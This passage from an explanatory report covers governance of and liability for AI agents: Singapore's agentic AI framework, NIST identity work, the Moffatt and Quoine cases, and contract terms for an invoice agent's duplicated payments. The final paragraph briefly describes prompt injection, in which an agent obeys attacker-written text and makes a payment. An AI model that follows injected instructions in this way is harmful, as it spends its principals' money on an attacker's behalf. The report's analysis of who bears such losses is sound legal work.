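Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. IMDA, the media and technology regulator, developed it for organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but Singapore's other laws still apply to them.

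Singapore's framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026). It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

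The invoice agent gets more attention under this approach than under the EU Act, because the approach focuses on the payment the agent can make. The company would not let the agent edit bank details and would keep the clerk's approval in step 7. The applicant agent would need a checkpoint before it sends rejections, much as it would under Article 14.

Singapore's framework does not assign fixed legal roles as the Act does. A company that deploys an agent should allocate responsibility among its own managers, technical staff and users, and agree on the remaining responsibilities with its vendors. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* distinguishes two groups of users. The first, which would include the suppliers who receive the agent's emails, needs to know about the agent and its limits and to have a human contact. The second, which would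 include the clerk who works with the agent, needs training. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that users should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they themselves are responsible for.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports new best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias. A company can make any of this advice binding on a vendor by writing it into their contract.

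### NIST's work on agent identity

Both the Act and Singapore's framework depend on knowing which agent acted and for whom, but neither supplies a technical standard for this. NIST has started work on one part of the problem, but so far it has published only the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and a request for comments. Companies do not yet have a finished guide that they could require their vendors to follow.

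The work is also voluntary, and following it wouldn't prove compliance with the EU Act. For now, a buyer has to specify the details itself, such as a separate identity for each agent and a log entry that names the person whose authority the agent used.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

A fine for breaking the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone for a lost job or a wrong payment. A small Canadian case is a useful starting point for harm to people outside the company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to another page on the website that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

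In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

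The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement that a consumer relied on. Its reasoning also fits an invoice agent that wrongly tells a supplier that the company will pay 12,400 euros. The company could hardly blame the agent. But the supplier would have to show that it reasonably relied on the message, which is difficult if it had agreed on 11,400 euros with the buyer.

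When an agent places an order, a separate question is whether the company is bound by a contract that none of its employees chose to make. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Programs on a cryptocurrency platform had made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed them. The court held that the trades were binding and that the reversal breached the platform's contract. Because the software followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. That test is harder to apply to an agent, whose instructions don't determine each action in advance. A court might instead examine the limits the company set and the warnings it received.

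Neither case helps a company whose agent harms only the company, for example by paying an invoice twice. The company can ask the supplier to return the money, but any claim against the agent's vendor or the payment platform depends mainly on the company's contracts with them. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products released after 9 December 2026, but it offers little help here because only natural persons can claim under it.

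### How contracts divide the loss

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, exclude indirect losses, and make the customer responsible for any use of its credentials. Suppose a fault in the vendor's retry software duplicates 20 payments of 11,400 euros, and 17 suppliers return the money. The agent costs 1,500 euros a month:

```
duplicate payments:       20 × 11,400 = 228,000
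returned by suppliers:    17 × 11,400 = 193,800
remaining loss:                          34,200
vendor's maximum share:   12 × 1,500  =  18,000
left with the customer:                  16,200
```

The customer receives the 18,000 euros only if it can prove that the vendor was at fault. The vendor may reply that the customer switched off an approval gate, or that the payment platform didn't recognise repeated requests. The platform may reply that it carried out valid instructions. The vendor and the platform may have no contract with each other, in which case the customer has to argue with each separately. After the PocketOS deletion, the company, the maker of its coding tool and Railway could each have blamed the others.

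Contracts can also put the risk on the customer from the start, as SAP does when it lets customers use other suppliers' MCP servers at their own risk. These contracts don't limit the rights of third parties, so a rejected applicant can still bring a claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer's contract with the vendor only affects whether it can recover the money from the vendor afterwards.

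A better contract would assign each loss to the party that could most easily have prevented it. The agent's vendor would pay if its software retried a payment with a new idempotency key or ignored a spending limit. The platform would pay if it executed the same key twice or accepted a token after confirming its cancellation. The customer would pay for losses caused by permissions broader than the task required, or by payments its own staff approved when shown the correct information. The cap on liability for these losses would need to be higher than a year's fees, and a vendor would probably charge more for accepting it.

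Losses from prompt injection are the hardest to assign this way. An attacker wrote the text, the vendor chose a model that followed it, the customer gave the agent permission to pay, and the platform received a valid request. If the contract doesn't mention this case, the customer will probably bear most of the loss, because the payment was made from its account with its own credentials.
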